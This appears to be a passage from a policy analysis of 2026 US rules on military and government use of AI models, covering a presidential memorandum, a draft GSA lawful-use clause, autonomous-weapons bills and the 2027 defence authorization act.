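Trump also barred vendors from disabling systems that troops depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. This rule addresses the most serious worry about a supplier's power, and it can coexist with a ban on certain uses. Anthropic could promise never to switch off Claude during an operation and still sue afterwards if the government breached the ban.

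The memorandum's protections for the public are less specific. Trump ruled out unlawful surveillance, which the law already prohibited. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, dismisses the language on constitutional rights as "lip service". The order that commanders remain accountable has more substance, because it means they cannot blame the model, but they can still do whatever the law allows.

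Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their buying procedures. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how this review would fit with the procurement guidelines that Congress had ordered on a slower schedule. The faster review may prevail by default, because the Pentagon would be signing contracts under the new procedures before the assessment framework existed.

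The General Services Administration's lawful-use clause for civilian agencies was still a draft when Tillipman analysed it. The draft would bar models from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies, which would go further than a ban on usage restrictions. For example, a welfare agency might ask a model to guess from claimants' names which of them were immigrants, when the developer had trained the model to decline. If the request was lawful, the developer might have to change the model as well as its contract. If this administration adopted the clause, a later one could withdraw it just as easily.

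### Bills and the annual defence act

As of April, Congress had not set a minimum accuracy for the AI models the Pentagon uses or prohibited any use of them. The Congressional Research Service wrote that month that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability, which was slightly too strong because the 2026 defence act had already ordered the assessment framework. On autonomous weapons, Congress had mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must notify it of waivers and of changes to Directive 3000.09, and report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

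Senators offered stricter rules in June 2026. Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. Four days later, Adam Schiff of California proposed design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wanted to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Another bill before Congress, S. 4656, counts weapons supervised by an operator as autonomous. A contract that used this definition would treat a weapon as autonomous even if an officer could veto its strikes.

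For its draft of the 2027 defence act, the Senate Armed Services Committee drew most heavily on a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats on defence. The committee's Republican majority accepted the bill's text, along with substantial parts of Senator Kelly's proposal. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Kelly wanted humans to retain authority over lethal force. The idea also has some support on the right. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) cited Vice President JD Vance's calls to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands.

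According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's draft would write the Pentagon's review process into law and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft left out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its independent testing office would check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave too few people to do the tests.

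The draft's requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control could also strengthen OpenAI's weapons clause. OpenAI could argue that such a law "requires human control", which is the clause's condition. The Pentagon could reply that the law requires only that an operator be able to take control, not that the operator do so.

The House draft was looser. It told the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft was far more detailed but did not directly address the existing power to waive reviews. The choice between the drafts matters for contracts because, if Congress only tells the Pentagon to write a policy, the Pentagon can later loosen most of it, which also loosens any contract clause tied to it.

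On 14 July a Senate motion to begin considering the bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House passed its version eight days later, and negotiators worked from that version and the Senate committee's draft. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text without a summary of its AI provisions. The opening titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include sections on standards for autonomous weapons against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Both chambers still had to pass the bill.

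Surveillance received less attention. The Arms Control Association found the Senate committee's protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. If legislation is meant to replace usage restrictions, surveillance should get more attention than autonomous weapons, because a Pentagon directive already covers autonomous weapons, while purchased data has very few rules of any kind. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also found important gaps in the senators' protections for civilians. In October, Allison McManus was still asking for robust limits in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress.

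The AI section of the Senate committee's summary doesn't cover whether suppliers may impose usage restrictions. Congress could therefore regulate autonomous weapons without addressing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

The Congressional Research Service names three broad options: writing the directive's requirements into law, demanding more notifications, and restricting funds. The first would stop the Pentagon from changing the requirements on its own, but would preserve the vague standard of "appropriate" human judgment. Notifications help Congress learn of decisions, though often after the Pentagon has made them. Notice of a waiver, for instance, may arrive up to 30 days later.

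A restriction on funds is the strongest of these tools. Congress could bar the Pentagon from spending money on any weapon for which a language model selects targets without an officer's approval, or on using AI to analyse purchased browsing histories of Americans. Federal officials generally may not spend money that Congress has withheld, whatever their contracts permit. The ban would apply to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and any open model the Pentagon ran itself, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers. Congress would have to define the forbidden use carefully and would usually have to renew the ban each year.
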